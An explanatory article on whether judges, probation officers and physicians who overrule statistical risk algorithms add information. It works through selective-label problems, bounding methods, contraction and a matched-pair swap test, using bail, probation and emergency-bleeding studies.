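# Do human overrides of algorithmic recommendations add information? The field evidence

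## What an override is and what it means for one to add information

Courts, hospitals, employers and welfare agencies use statistical algorithms to help decide individual cases. One algorithm estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and another how likely an emergency patient with internal bleeding is to come to harm if sent home. In most of these places a person can overrule the algorithm. The usual defence is that the person knows things the algorithm doesn't, because they have talked to the patient or read the police report, but a common worry is that people also bring back the inconsistency and bias that led the institution to adopt an algorithm.

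*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes bail decisions in a notation that also suits most other settings. The algorithm turns a set of facts X about the defendant, such as age at first arrest and number of prior arrests, into a risk score, which ranks cases by predicted risk. The designer picks a threshold on that score, and the algorithm recommends release for defendants at or below it and detention for those above it. The judge then looks at the score, the recommendation and the rest of the file, forms her own estimate of the risk, and applies her own threshold.

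An override is a final human decision that differs from the algorithm's recommendation. An override is harsh if it imposes a burden the algorithm advised against, such as detention or an investigation, and lenient if it spares someone a burden the algorithm recommended.

Observable information means the facts that the algorithm uses. Private information means the facts that the human has and the algorithm does not use, whether or not they predict anything. The word "private" is slightly misleading, because these facts need not be secret. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the judge's risk report lists the defendant's race, gender and address and describes the charges in detail, all of which counts as private information because the algorithm does not use it.

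A count of overrides leaves out cases where a judge disagrees with a recommendation but follows it anyway. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%, which is consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A low override rate may therefore mean that judges agree with the recommendations, or that they disagree but want to avoid the consequences of overriding.

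### Four sources of override

The simplest reason for an override is a different threshold. Suppose the algorithm is set to recommend detention above a 30% risk of missing court, and the judge prefers to detain above 20%. She will override every recommendation to release a defendant whose risk is between 20% and 30%, even though she ranks defendants by risk exactly as the algorithm does.

She may also weight the observable information differently. For example, she may think being on probation matters more than the score allows. Many pretrial scores are deliberately simple sums of points, so a different weighting could improve on them, but it could easily do worse. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examines US federal probation, where officers must justify each discretionary override of a 15-item risk tool. The most common reason was substance abuse, cited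 in about a quarter of the cases with a recorded reason. The tool already scores substance abuse, so officers who cite it are giving it extra weight.

Defenders of overrides usually have private information in mind as the source of what an override adds. In the same probation data, officers cited mental health problems, which are not among the tool's five scored areas, in 14% of cases.

The last source is noise, meaning variation in human decisions that is unrelated to the outcome being predicted. In the standard example, the economists Eren and Mocan found that Louisiana judges gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by the state university's football team. A football result is technically private information, since the judge has it and no algorithm uses it, but acting on it produces noise.

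A single override can mix several of these. Some overrides also serve a different goal, such as carrying out a policy of closely supervising everyone convicted of a sex offence, whatever their score.

### What it takes for a decision to carry information

Let Y be the outcome, say whether the defendant would miss court if released, and let D be the human's decision. D adds information if it helps predict Y even after taking account of everything the algorithm uses:

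P(Y | X, D) ≠ P(Y | X)

Suppose we split all the defendants with identical inputs X by what the judge decided. Her decisions carry information if the people she wanted to detain would have missed court more often than the people she released, and none if both groups would have missed court at the same rate.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) defines added information this way. For a human to add information, some private fact U must affect both the outcome and the human's judgement.

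This rules out most of the sources above. A judge with a different threshold is still applying a rule to X, so her decision adds no information once X is known. Noise adds none by definition. Reweighting adds nothing to X, but it can add information to the score, because the score may summarize X poorly. Anyone who claims that overrides add information therefore has to specify whether they add it to X or to the score. If a judge improves on a crude score only by using the score's inputs better, a better algorithm could do the same without her.

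The definition also does not require the human to be right. A judge who read private information backwards, and so detained the safer defendants, would satisfy it. A decision may also predict an outcome because it changed the outcome, which is a particular problem when the decision is an offer of help. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which examines college advisers who use information unavailable to an algorithm to target support to students, treats this kind of statistical link as necessary but not sufficient for expertise. Bail decisions pose a further difficulty because nobody observes whether a detained defendant would have come to court.

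### Why information is not enough

A decision is better only if it lowers the expected loss, meaning the average harm from mistakes, with worse kinds of mistakes counting for more. A decision can carry information without lowering that loss.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 defendants with identical inputs, of whom 200 would miss court if released. A judge detains 200 of the defendants, of whom 60 (30%) would have missed court. Of the 800 she releases, 140 (17.5%) miss court. The algorithm gives all 1,000 the same 20% risk, so the judge clearly has information beyond the algorithm's inputs.

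If we now count a missed court date and a needless detention as equally bad, at one unit of harm each, following the recommendation leads to 200 units. The judge's decisions lead to 280, with 140 from missed dates and 140 from needless detentions. She had real information but made things worse, because when the two mistakes are equally bad, detention makes sense only above a 50% risk, and the people she picked out were at 30%.

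If a missed date is three times as bad as a needless detention, the result reverses and the judge does better than the recommendation. Total harm is 600 units under the recommendation and 560 under her decisions. Detention now makes sense above a 25% risk, and her information separates defendants above that threshold from those below it. For these defendants, her information can improve on the best single rule for the whole group only if the break-even risk lies between 17.5% and 30%, because outside that range the same decision is right for everyone.

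People can also waste good information by using it badly. Alur, Laine and colleagues illustrate this with a forecasting problem in which the outcome is the sum of X, which the algorithm and the expert both have, U, which only the expert has, and random noise. The algorithm forecasts X. The expert registers only whether X and U are each positive or negative, scores each as plus or minus one, and adds some noise of her own.

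Suppose, for example, that X is 4 or −4 and U is 1 or −1, each equally likely and independent of the other. The expert's noise has a variance of 1, and chance plays no part in the outcome. The algorithm's mean squared error is 1, because it misses U. The expert's is 10, because she reads 4 as 1 and −4 as −1, and then adds noise. Her forecast is much less accurate, but it contains U. If we subtract her crude reading of X from her forecast and add half of the remainder to the algorithm's forecast, the error falls to 0.5, lower than that of either forecast alone.

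Whether a person should have the final say is a separate question from whether anyone should record her opinion. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, build a method on this distinction. They look for groups of cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart and use human judgement where people can. They found that algorithms often beat people on average, but that human judgement could still improve predictions for particular cases identifiable in advance.

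People do not seem to be this selective on their own. In the experiments in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants forecast demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's forecast. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using about the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information. They relied on the algorithm too much when they had such information and too little when they did not, which raised their prediction error by 20–61%.

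### Meehl's broken leg

The argument about when to overrule a formula is much older than machine learning. Its best-known example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because hardly anyone in the data had one. Any sensible person would drop the formula, because the broken leg is enough to predict that he will stay home.

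Meehl's broken-leg example was a real concession to clinicians, who had long objected that a rate for a group need not hold for an individual. But a broken leg is rare, an X-ray can confirm it, and everyone agrees that it will keep someone from going out that evening. A defendant's sullen manner in court meets none of these conditions. Meehl and his later co-authors accepted that such exceptions exist but argued that people think they see them far too often.

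When there are only two options, an override is right exactly when the recommendation was wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overrides therefore help only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. If the formula is right 80% of the time, the human has to identify the unusual group of cases in which it is wrong more often than right.

Suppose that 10 cases in 1,000 contain a true broken leg and the formula gets all 10 wrong. It is right in 80% of the rest. A clinician spots all 10 but also sees a broken leg in 50 ordinary cases, a false alarm rate of only 5%. The formula was right in 40 of those 50. Her 60 overrides fix 20 mistakes and create 40 new ones, so she would have done better to make none. The overrides still carry information, since the formula was wrong in a third of the cases she overrode and in a fifth of the cases she left alone.

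Later research mostly favoured the formula. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, gathered 136 studies that compared human judgement with a mechanical rule, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violation. The rule was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the humans were clearly more accurate in 8. In most of the studies the humans had all of the rule's information and more, and in none did the rule have more. In one study from 1943, college counsellors predicted students' grades using interviews, personality inventories and extra test scores. They did only as well as a two-variable equation when predicting women's grades, and worse when predicting men's. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a later review of Meehl's work,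 concluded that his view had held up well. However, these studies compare a person alone with a formula alone, whereas someone deciding whether to override has already seen the formula's answer. Comparing accuracy also cannot show whether the less accurate of the two still had something useful to add.

Probation studies test more directly whether overrides add information. Cohen and colleagues examined 259,571 people under US federal supervision, whom the risk tool had sorted into four levels. Officers overrode the level for about 11% of them, nearly always upwards. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a person who was later rearrested had a higher risk level than a person who was not, counting ties as half, so levels assigned at random would score about 0.5. Among people with overrides, the original levels scored 0.67 and the adjusted levels 0.56. Much of that drop came from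 the policy of moving people with sex-offence convictions to the top level. For discretionary overrides alone, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.63. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* reports a similar pattern in Ontario, Canada, where officers overrode 15.4% of cases, 94.1% of them upwards, and the adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less accurately than the original ones.

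The federal figures show that officers did badly at re-sorting the people whose risk levels they overrode. They don't show whether officers chose the right people to override, because everyone in that comparison had an override. An earlier study of the same tool, summarised by Cohen and colleagues, gives more direct evidence on that question. Across 58,524 assessments, it found that people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others at the same original risk level. This is roughly what we would expect if the overrides added no information, but it isn't conclusive, since closer supervision may have prevented some offences among people who really were riskier.

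### Three judges with the same override rate

A high override rate alone is not evidence of a problem or of expertise.

Suppose three judges each see 1,000 comparable defendants. A risk score sorts each judge's defendants into ten groups of 100. The number in each group who would miss court if released, from the safest group to the riskiest, is 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 16, 22, 30 and 40. The algorithm recommends releasing the eight safest groups, so following it would give a release rate (the share of defendants released before trial) of 80%. Of the 800 people released, 80 (10%) would miss court.

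Judge Adams trusts the score but is stricter than its designer, so she detains the whole eighth group. Judge Brown detains half of the eighth group and releases half of the ninth, using private information about who has a stable home. Of the 50 people she releases from each group, only 4 from the eighth and 5 from the ninth miss court. Judge Clark also detains half of the eighth group and releases half of the ninth, but he chooses according to his mood. Of the 50 people he releases from each group, 11 from the eighth and 15 from the ninth miss court, the same as random selection would produce on average.

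| Judge | Reason for overriding | Overrides | Released | Missed court, of those released | Algorithm at the same release rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | Stricter threshold | 100 (all harsh) | 700 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Brown | Private information | 100 (50 harsh, 50 lenient) | 800 | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Clark | Noise | 100 (50 harsh, 50 lenient) | 800 | 10.5% | 10.0% |

All three override 10% of recommendations. Brown and Clark also have the same release rate, the same split between harsh and lenient overrides, and overrides in the same score groups, so we can distinguish them only by the outcomes.

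Outcomes can also mislead when judges release different numbers of people. Adams and Brown have almost the same share of missed court dates, but Adams achieves this by releasing fewer people, and the algorithm would do exactly as well if its threshold moved to release 700. Brown does better than the algorithm while releasing as many people as it recommends. Angelova and colleagues therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. Any gap that remains must come from ranking defendants differently, which could reflect private information, noise, or a better or worse weighting of observable information.

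Real judges can be as hard to tell apart as Brown and Clark. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the judges who did better than the algorithm and those who did worse overrode it at similar rates, in similar parts of the score range, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics.

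## Why the outcomes of overrides are often missing, and how they are estimated

A real court could count how many of the people Judge Brown released missed a hearing, but not how many people would have missed one if the algorithm had decided. The algorithm would have released 50 people whom she detained, and nobody can know whether they would have turned up.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome of a case, and labels are selective when we see outcomes only for cases that received a certain decision. For the rest, we lack the counterfactual outcome, which is what would have happened had the decision gone the other way.

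In bail cases, the court learns whether a defendant will come to his hearings only if the judge releases him. Outcomes are therefore available for lenient overrides, where the judge releases someone the algorithm would detain, but not for harsh ones, where she detains someone the algorithm would release. If a detained defendant would have come to every hearing, court records can't show that the judge was wrong to detain him.

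Lenient overrides are therefore easier to study, but their outcomes alone don't show whether the judge chose well. Suppose a judge releases 50 people whom the algorithm would have detained, and 10 of them miss court. To know whether she chose the right 50, we would also need the rate at which similar people she kept in jail would have missed court. If that rate is also 20%, she did no better than choosing at random.

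*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) treats bail, hiring and medical diagnosis as versions of one problem. An employer learns how long the people it hired stay in the job, but not how long the rejected applicants would have stayed. A doctor who orders a stress test learns whether the patient had a heart attack, but one who doesn't may never find out. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* uses the example of lending, where a bank sees repayment only when it grants the loan.

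In child welfare, unlike in bail, outcomes are recorded for harsh overrides, where a worker investigates a family against the algorithm's recommendation, but not for lenient ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) examines a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. The data show whether a child went into care outside the home within 730 days, but only for the calls that workers chose to investigate.

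The same outcomes are missing from the algorithm's training data. As De-Arteaga and colleagues point out, a model trained on released defendants estimates how risky a type of defendant is only among those whom judges thought safe enough to release. Suppose judges release men with a record of violence only when a relative comes to court to vouch for them. If the data don't mention relatives, the model will rate men with a record of violence as fairly safe, because earlier judges chose well whom to release. It will then recommend releasing the men whom nobody vouches for, and a judge who overrides that recommendation will be correcting the model's error.

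### One hundred missing outcomes

Suppose an algorithm recommends that a judge release 800 of her defendants. She detains 100 of them and releases the other 700, of whom 84 (12%) commit an offence before trial. How many of the 800 would have committed an offence before trial if she had followed the recommendation?

The 84 would presumably have offended anyway. To them we have to add k, the unknown number of the 100 detained people who would have offended if released. The algorithm's misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who offend, is then:

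(84 + k) / 800

The algorithm's rate would be 10.5% if none of the 100 had offended and 23% if all of them had. The court's records are consistent with any rate in that range, so the algorithm's rate could be lower than the judge's 12% or almost twice as high.

At k = 12, the people she detained were exactly as risky on average as the people she released, so her overrides were no better at picking out dangerous people than a lottery among the 800. Below 12, the overrides were harmful because she jailed the safer people and released the riskier ones. Above 12, she was at least picking people of above-average risk.

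A lottery is a weak benchmark, though, because the algorithm could also have released only 700 people by using a stricter threshold. Suppose 22 of the 100 people it ranked as riskiest among the 800 would have offended. If it had detained those 100 instead, 62 + k of the remaining 700 would have offended, compared with the judge's 84. The judge does better than the stricter threshold only if k is above 22.

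| Detained people who would have offended (k) | Algorithm releasing 800 | Algorithm releasing its safest 700 | Judge releasing 700 | The 100 overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.1% | 9.6% | 12.0% | Harmful: worse than a lottery |
| 12 | 12.0% | 10.6% | 12.0% | Useless: same as a lottery |
| 22 | 13.3% | 12.0% | 12.0% | No better than a stricter threshold |
| 40 | 15.5% | 14.6% | 12.0% | Useful: better than a stricter threshold |

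Even at k = 40, she has jailed 60 people who would have done nothing wrong, so the relative harm of the two mistakes still matters. But weighing them requires at least a rough estimate of k.

### Imputing outcomes from similar released cases

The obvious way to estimate k is to look at people who resemble the 100 but were released. If the judge detained a 22-year-old with two prior arrests and a drug charge, a researcher can use the offence rate of released 22-year-olds with the same number of prior arrests and the same type of charge. In practice, researchers do this matching with a statistical model. Another version gives extra weight to released defendants who resemble detained ones.

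This works only if, among people with the same recorded facts X, those whom judges detained would have offended at the same rate as those whom judges released:

P(Y | X, detained) = P(Y | X, released)

In this case, statisticians call the outcomes missing at random, given X. But if X consists of the algorithm's inputs, the equation also implies that the judge's decision adds no information to them. Using outcomes imputed this way to test whether overrides add information therefore assumes that they don't.

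Suppose matching gives k = 15, but the judge had read 100 alarming police reports and the true number is 40. The researcher will then estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at 12.4% instead of 15.5%. This kind of error makes the algorithm look too good whenever judges have private information and use it well, and too bad if what they see in court misleads them.

Richer data help, because a researcher who can also match on the police report needs a weaker assumption. But they don't help with a second requirement, that every kind of defendant must have some chance of release. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this requirement often fails because experts all decide the easiest cases the same way, so no outcome is ever observed for them. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. Weighting can't fix this. If judges release one in 50 defendants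 of some type, that one person has to represent all 50, and if they release none, there is nobody to weight. The model can still produce an estimate for such cases, but only by extrapolating from different ones.

One proposal is to trust the experts where they agree. If a case has less than a 5% chance of receiving the decision that reveals its outcome, the method treats the human prediction as the outcome. A test on Allegheny hotline data from 2010 to 2014 used only the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The method did not change measured accuracy, probably because there were few calls that workers were almost certain not to investigate.

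They then altered the data to imitate workers who investigate at the slightest suspicion and are right about every call they leave alone. A model trained only on the observed outcomes now did badly on the calls nobody had investigated, and a test limited to observed outcomes didn't reveal this. The test's failure is a good reason to distrust accuracy figures based only on cases with known outcomes.

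The method may be a sensible way to train an algorithm, but using it to judge overrides would be circular, since it counts the experts as right wherever they agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a misconception.

### Worst-case and best-case bounds

A more cautious researcher can report the whole range from 10.5% to 23% instead of guessing. These bounds need no assumption about why the judge detained the people she did. Their width is the share of outcomes that are missing, here 100 out of 800, or 12.5 percentage points. If she had overridden only 8 of the 800 recommendations, the range would be one percentage point wide and might well settle the question. When there are many overrides, which is when people most want to know, the range is usually too wide to settle it.

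An extra assumption narrows the range. In one of his checks, Rambachan assumes that detained defendants would have failed to appear at no more than a chosen multiple of the rate among released defendants. If the multiple is two, then at most 24 of the 100 people in the example would have offended, and the algorithm's rate is at most 13.5%. Researchers have to choose the multiple without the missing outcomes, which they would need to check whether two is right.

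Cases decided by other judges are a better source of information. Many courts assign cases by rota or shift, so each judge sees a comparable mix of defendants. Researchers call this quasi-random assignment. If one judge detains a certain kind of defendant and another releases them, researchers can use the second judge's cases to estimate what the first judge's defendants would have done if released.

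Suppose the colleague also has 800 defendants whom the algorithm would release. She releases 780 of them, and 100 offend. The outcomes of the other 20 are missing, so between 100 and 120 of the 800 would have offended if she had released them all. Since the two groups are comparable, roughly the same number should apply to the first judge's 800. The first judge released 84 people who offended, so between about 16 and 36 of the 100 she detained would have offended.

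The range for k has shrunk from 0–100 to 16–36, and we now know the algorithm's misconduct rate is between 12.5% and 15%. The first judge therefore did better than a lottery, but we still can't tell whether she did better than a stricter threshold, because 22 is within the range for k.

This argument requires that the two judges' cases be comparable, that there be enough of them for chance differences to be small, and that a defendant would behave the same way whichever judge released him. The judges can differ in how perceptive they are and in what they care about. The argument also requires a very lenient colleague, because the bounds are wide again if the most lenient judge in the courthouse releases only 600 of her 800 defendants. Angelova and colleagues deal with this by extrapolating the pattern across judges to release rates that few judges reach, which requires a further assumption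 about the pattern's shape.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced a method they call contraction, which also relies on differences in leniency. It compares an algorithm with human decision-makers using only outcomes that somebody has observed. It works like this:

1. Find the most lenient judge. Suppose she hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 126 offend.
2. Rank those 900 people by the algorithm's risk score.
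3. Choose a stricter judge with comparable cases. Suppose he releases 800 of his 1,000 defendants, and 96 of them offend.
4. On paper, send the riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 back to jail until only 800 are left.
5. Count the offences among those 800. If 35 of the 100 people removed had offended, 91 offenders remain.
6. Compare the two groups. Both have a release rate of 80%, and the algorithm's has 91 offenders against the stricter judge's 96.

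The stricter judge and the algorithm each chose additional people to detain beyond those the lenient judge would detain, and the algorithm chose slightly better. The comparison required no imputation, because the lenient judge had released all 800 people in the algorithm's group.

The procedure can only shrink the released group. To add someone, a researcher would need to know what one of the lenient judge's 100 detained defendants would have done if released. Contraction therefore can't evaluate an algorithm's recommendations to release a larger share of defendants than she did, or to release defendants whom every judge detains. The comparison also depends on the cases of the most lenient judge or judges, which may be few.

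A less obvious problem is that the algorithm didn't choose all the detentions in its own group. The lenient judge chose the first 100, using what she learned in the courtroom. If she is unusually good at spotting dangerous people, she has removed the hardest cases before the algorithm starts, and the algorithm gets credit for her skill. For a fair comparison, the lenient and strict judges should differ in how readily they detain defendants, but not in how well they identify the dangerous ones.

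Real judges may differ in accuracy as well as severity. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives a made-up example from liability cases, in which 600 of 1,000 people were negligent and 400 were diligent. The judge who finds the most people liable is also the most accurate, blaming 570 of the negligent people and only 20 of the diligent ones. The judge who finds the fewest people liable blames 330 of the negligent and 180 of the diligent. A researcher who thought these judges differed only in severity would expect the first to blame more diligent people, but the second blames nine times as many.

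### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) made this approach prominent by applying it to bail in New York City, using records of arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) uses the same records and counts 758,027 cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant.

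Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine learning model on defendants whom judges had released, then simulated a policy of releasing people in order of predicted risk. The simulated policy could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" in these figures means failing to appear in court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York's rules.

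These simulations release some people whom the judges had detained, so they depend partly on imputed outcomes. The researchers therefore ran another test, starting with the people whom the most lenient judges had released. The algorithm chose which of them to detain, and the researchers compared the result with what stricter judges had achieved on comparable cases. The algorithm again chose better. Imputation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but this test covers only the algorithm's choice of extra people to detain. The larger claim, that courts could safely release many people who are now in jail, depends more on imputed outcomes.

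Another objection is that the judges may have put other goals ahead of court attendance, such as reducing violent crime or racial disparities in who goes to jail. In the researchers' simulations, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and a policy could achieve the gains while also reducing racial disparities.

The part of the study most relevant to private information is a second model, which predicted the judges' own decisions. The researchers trained it on the recorded facts and the judges' past decisions, without any data on outcomes. They then simulated a policy of detaining the defendants whom the model predicted judges would usually detain. This policy did better than the judges' actual decisions.

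Outcomes improved when judges' decisions were replaced with a model's predictions of what judges would usually decide. This suggests that many of the judges' departures from their usual practice were noise, or responses to things like a defendant's manner that they read wrongly. If most departures had reflected important information about the defendant, the replacement should have made outcomes worse. The result doesn't show that every judge's departures were noise. The model learned from many judges at once, so it also averaged out their individual quirks, and some of its advantage may come from pooling their opinions.

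The judges in this study never saw the algorithm's predictions, so the study does not measure overrides. A judge who had seen them might have followed most of them and disagreed only when she knew something unusual, or she might have disagreed mostly when the algorithm was right. The study supports the narrower conclusion that judges deciding without the algorithm ranked defendants by risk less accurately than it did. That agrees with the research Grove and Meehl reviewed, and it is consistent with judges having useful information but combining it badly with everything else.

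### Could anything justify the judge's choices?

Rambachan argues that the New York comparison needs strong assumptions because it pools the judges together. It assumes that all judges weigh the two kinds of mistake in the same way for every type of defendant, and that their private information doesn't differ from judge to judge. His test drops these assumptions and examines one judge at a time. He checks whether any combination of preferences and private information, however odd, would make that judge's choices sensible.

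The test begins with a model of a rational judge who releases people if their risk of missing court is below her threshold. She has accurate beliefs about how that risk varies with the recorded facts, and she may know any number of unrecorded facts too. Her threshold can depend on some characteristics, such as age if she is more lenient towards the young, but not on all of them. She uses the others only to predict whether someone will come to court.

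Take defendants who are alike in the characteristics that may affect her threshold, and sort them into groups by predicted risk. Let R(g) be the share of the people she released from group g who missed court. Let U(h) be the highest possible share of the people she detained from group h who would have missed court, using bounds from lenient judges. If she is rational, then for every pair of groups g and h:

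R(g) ≤ U(h)

Suppose that 45% of the young defendants a judge released from the riskiest group missed court, and that at most 30% of the young defendants she detained from the safest group would have done so. Releasing the first set makes sense only if her threshold for detention is at least 45%, and detaining the second makes sense only if it is at most 30%, so no threshold justifies both. Private information can't justify both either, because whatever she knew about these defendants, 45% is the actual rate among those she released and 30% is the highest possible rate among those she detained. She could have done better by detaining more of the riskiest group and releasing more of the safest.

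No judge can fail the test unless we limit both the preferences she might have and the values the missing outcomes might take. If every recorded fact may affect her threshold, she can have a different threshold for each type of defendant, so any pattern of decisions can be justified. If the missing outcomes can take any value, we can always assume that everyone she detained would have missed court if released.

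Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. He predicted risk with a model trained on defendants whom other judges had released. For each judge, he then compared the defendants the judge released from the riskier half with those the judge detained from the safer half.

Before any correction for multiple testing, 48% to 56% of the judges failed the test at the usual 5% significance level. Running 25 tests will produce some false alarms, and correcting for them lowered the share to between 20% and 32%, depending on which characteristics could affect the threshold. The share was lowest, at five of the 25 judges, when both race and age could affect it, so Rambachan describes the result as at least 20% of judges making systematic prediction mistakes.

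The worst misrankings all involved defendants at the extremes of predicted risk. The judges acted as though very risky and very safe defendants were more alike than they are. In the article's example, two groups have true risks of 80% and 20%, but the decision-maker believes they are 67% and 33%.

A failed test doesn't prove that the judge predicted badly, because her preferences might depend on something that the test rules out. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which judges may hear about in court but the data don't record. These would undermine the result if they made a defendant more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to detain him. A single parent of small children could easily fit that description, but there would have to be enough such defendants to move the averages.

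Another possible weakness is that lenient and strict judges may have seen different kinds of defendants. Rambachan checked for this and found no sign of it except among young Black defendants, where the differences were small. The exception deserves some attention because, when the threshold could depend on race and age, three quarters of the judges who failed before the correction had their largest misranking among Black defendants. The results also predate New York's 2019 change to its bail law, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether they hold under the new rules.

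Passing the test means only that some combination of preferences and private information could explain the judge's choices. That combination might be strange, so passing doesn't prove that the judge chose wisely.

Rambachan also simulated replacing the judges who failed with an algorithm. Because many outcomes are missing, he compared the worst result each policy could have had, counting both missed court dates and needless detentions as harms. When the algorithm took over only the decisions at the extremes of predicted risk, it never did worse than the judges and sometimes did 20% better. Letting it take over every decision brought no improvement or made things worse if a needless detention was between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date.

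One explanation is that even these judges had useful private information about defendants in the middle of the range, where the score is less informative. That would be the strongest evidence in favor of overrides in any of the New York work. But the result is only a hint, because it describes a worst case and doesn't estimate what would actually happen. As in the study by Kleinberg and colleagues, the judges hadn't seen the algorithm's predictions.

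### Recent work on inference

Researchers are still working out how much they can learn when outcomes are missing in this way. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, first posted in June 2026, Liu, Molinari and Velez ask whether an existing algorithm is on the frontier of accuracy and fairness for two groups. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other algorithm could be more accurate for either group, or fairer, without doing worse on another of these measures.

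They first allow outcomes to be missing for any reason. Even then, for a particular way of measuring accuracy and fairness, they can sometimes show that the existing algorithm is not on the frontier. They then construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This is possible because any guess about the missing outcomes must apply to both algorithms. A guess that makes one look better may also make the other look better, so it can be clear which is better even when it is unclear how well each performs.

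To locate the whole frontier exactly and put confidence limits around it, Liu and colleagues assume that outcomes are missing at random given the recorded facts, and that every type of person has a real chance of the decision that reveals the outcome. Imputation requires the same two assumptions, and the first rules out private information. That may be tolerable for choosing between algorithms, which is the subject of their work. Its empirical applications are still under development. The first part of the work is more useful for studying overrides because it does not need to assume that the human knew nothing extra.

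*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data all of these methods try to repair came from the same decision system that researchers hope to improve. Randomising which cases come with a recommendation makes the cases with and without one comparable, but outcomes are still missing for the people whom judges detain.

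## Testing whether a human decision carries information the algorithm lacks

In some settings, researchers can see the outcome whichever way the human decides. A hospital that sends a bleeding patient home usually finds out if he gets worse, because he comes back. Researchers can then test directly whether human decisions help predict outcomes after accounting for the algorithm's inputs. Alur and colleagues proposed a simple test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and tried it on emergency patients. Another group later adapted it to college advising, where it is much harder to interpret.

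### Swapping decisions within matched pairs

Suppose two patients, Mr Ford and Mr Gray, have identical values on every input to a risk score. A physician admits Ford and sends Gray home. Ford then needs urgent treatment to stop his bleeding, and Gray recovers. If the physician's decisions carry no information beyond the score's inputs, she was just as likely to admit Gray and send Ford home, which would have been wrong for both patients. She could have been right about one pair by luck, but luck is a poor explanation if her actual choices are consistently more accurate than the swapped ones across many pairs.

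The test works like this:

1. Match cases into pairs whose inputs are identical, or as close as the data allow.
2. Count the mistakes in the real decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, and swap the two decisions if it lands heads.
4. Count the mistakes in this artificial dataset.
5. Repeat the coin tosses many times, say 1,000.
6. Find the share of artificial datasets with fewer mistakes than the real one, counting ties as half. This is, roughly, the p-value.

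A small p-value means that decisions with no information beyond the inputs would rarely fit the outcomes so well. The test doesn't require a theory of how the physician thinks or a particular algorithm to compare her with. No algorithm limited to these inputs can tell Ford from Gray, so a positive result is evidence that her decisions carry information unavailable to any of them.

A swap changes the number of mistakes only if the two patients received different decisions and had different outcomes, so most pairs don't affect the result. When a swap does change the number, it either adds one needless admission and one missed case or removes one of each. The test's result is therefore the same however we weigh the two kinds of mistake, and a physician can't pass merely by using a more cautious threshold than the score's designer.

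Suppose there are 100 pairs, of which only six differ in both decision and outcome. In five of the six, the physician admitted the patient who got worse. In the other, she sent that patient home. If she had no extra information, these are six coin tosses. An artificial dataset beats the real one only if all six come out right, which has a chance of 1/64, and ties with it if exactly five do, which has a chance of 6/64. The p-value is:

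1/64 + ½ × 6/64 = 4/64 ≈ 0.06

This narrowly misses the usual 5% cut-off. A conventional sign test would count ties in full and give a p-value of 7/64, or 0.11, so with six informative pairs the handling of ties affects the p-value noticeably.

### Emergency patients with internal bleeding

The five-to-one split comes from the smallest run in Alur and colleagues' study, where the simulated p-value was 0.061. They examined 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals in one American health system with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which adds up points for nine facts, such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and liver disease, to give a total from 0 to 23. Guidelines suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

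The researchers treated admitting a patient as a prediction of an adverse outcome, defined as needing urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or returning within 30 days after being sent home.

The physicians' decisions were less accurate than the score. They were right 55% of the time, while admitting everyone with a score of 2 or more would have been right 60% of the time. Much of this gap reflects the physicians' caution. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% of all patients had an adverse outcome. They admitted 99% of the patients who had an adverse outcome, and the rule would have admitted 98%.

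The swap test gave a different picture:

| Pairs of patients | Real decisions fitted better | Swapped decisions fitted better | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
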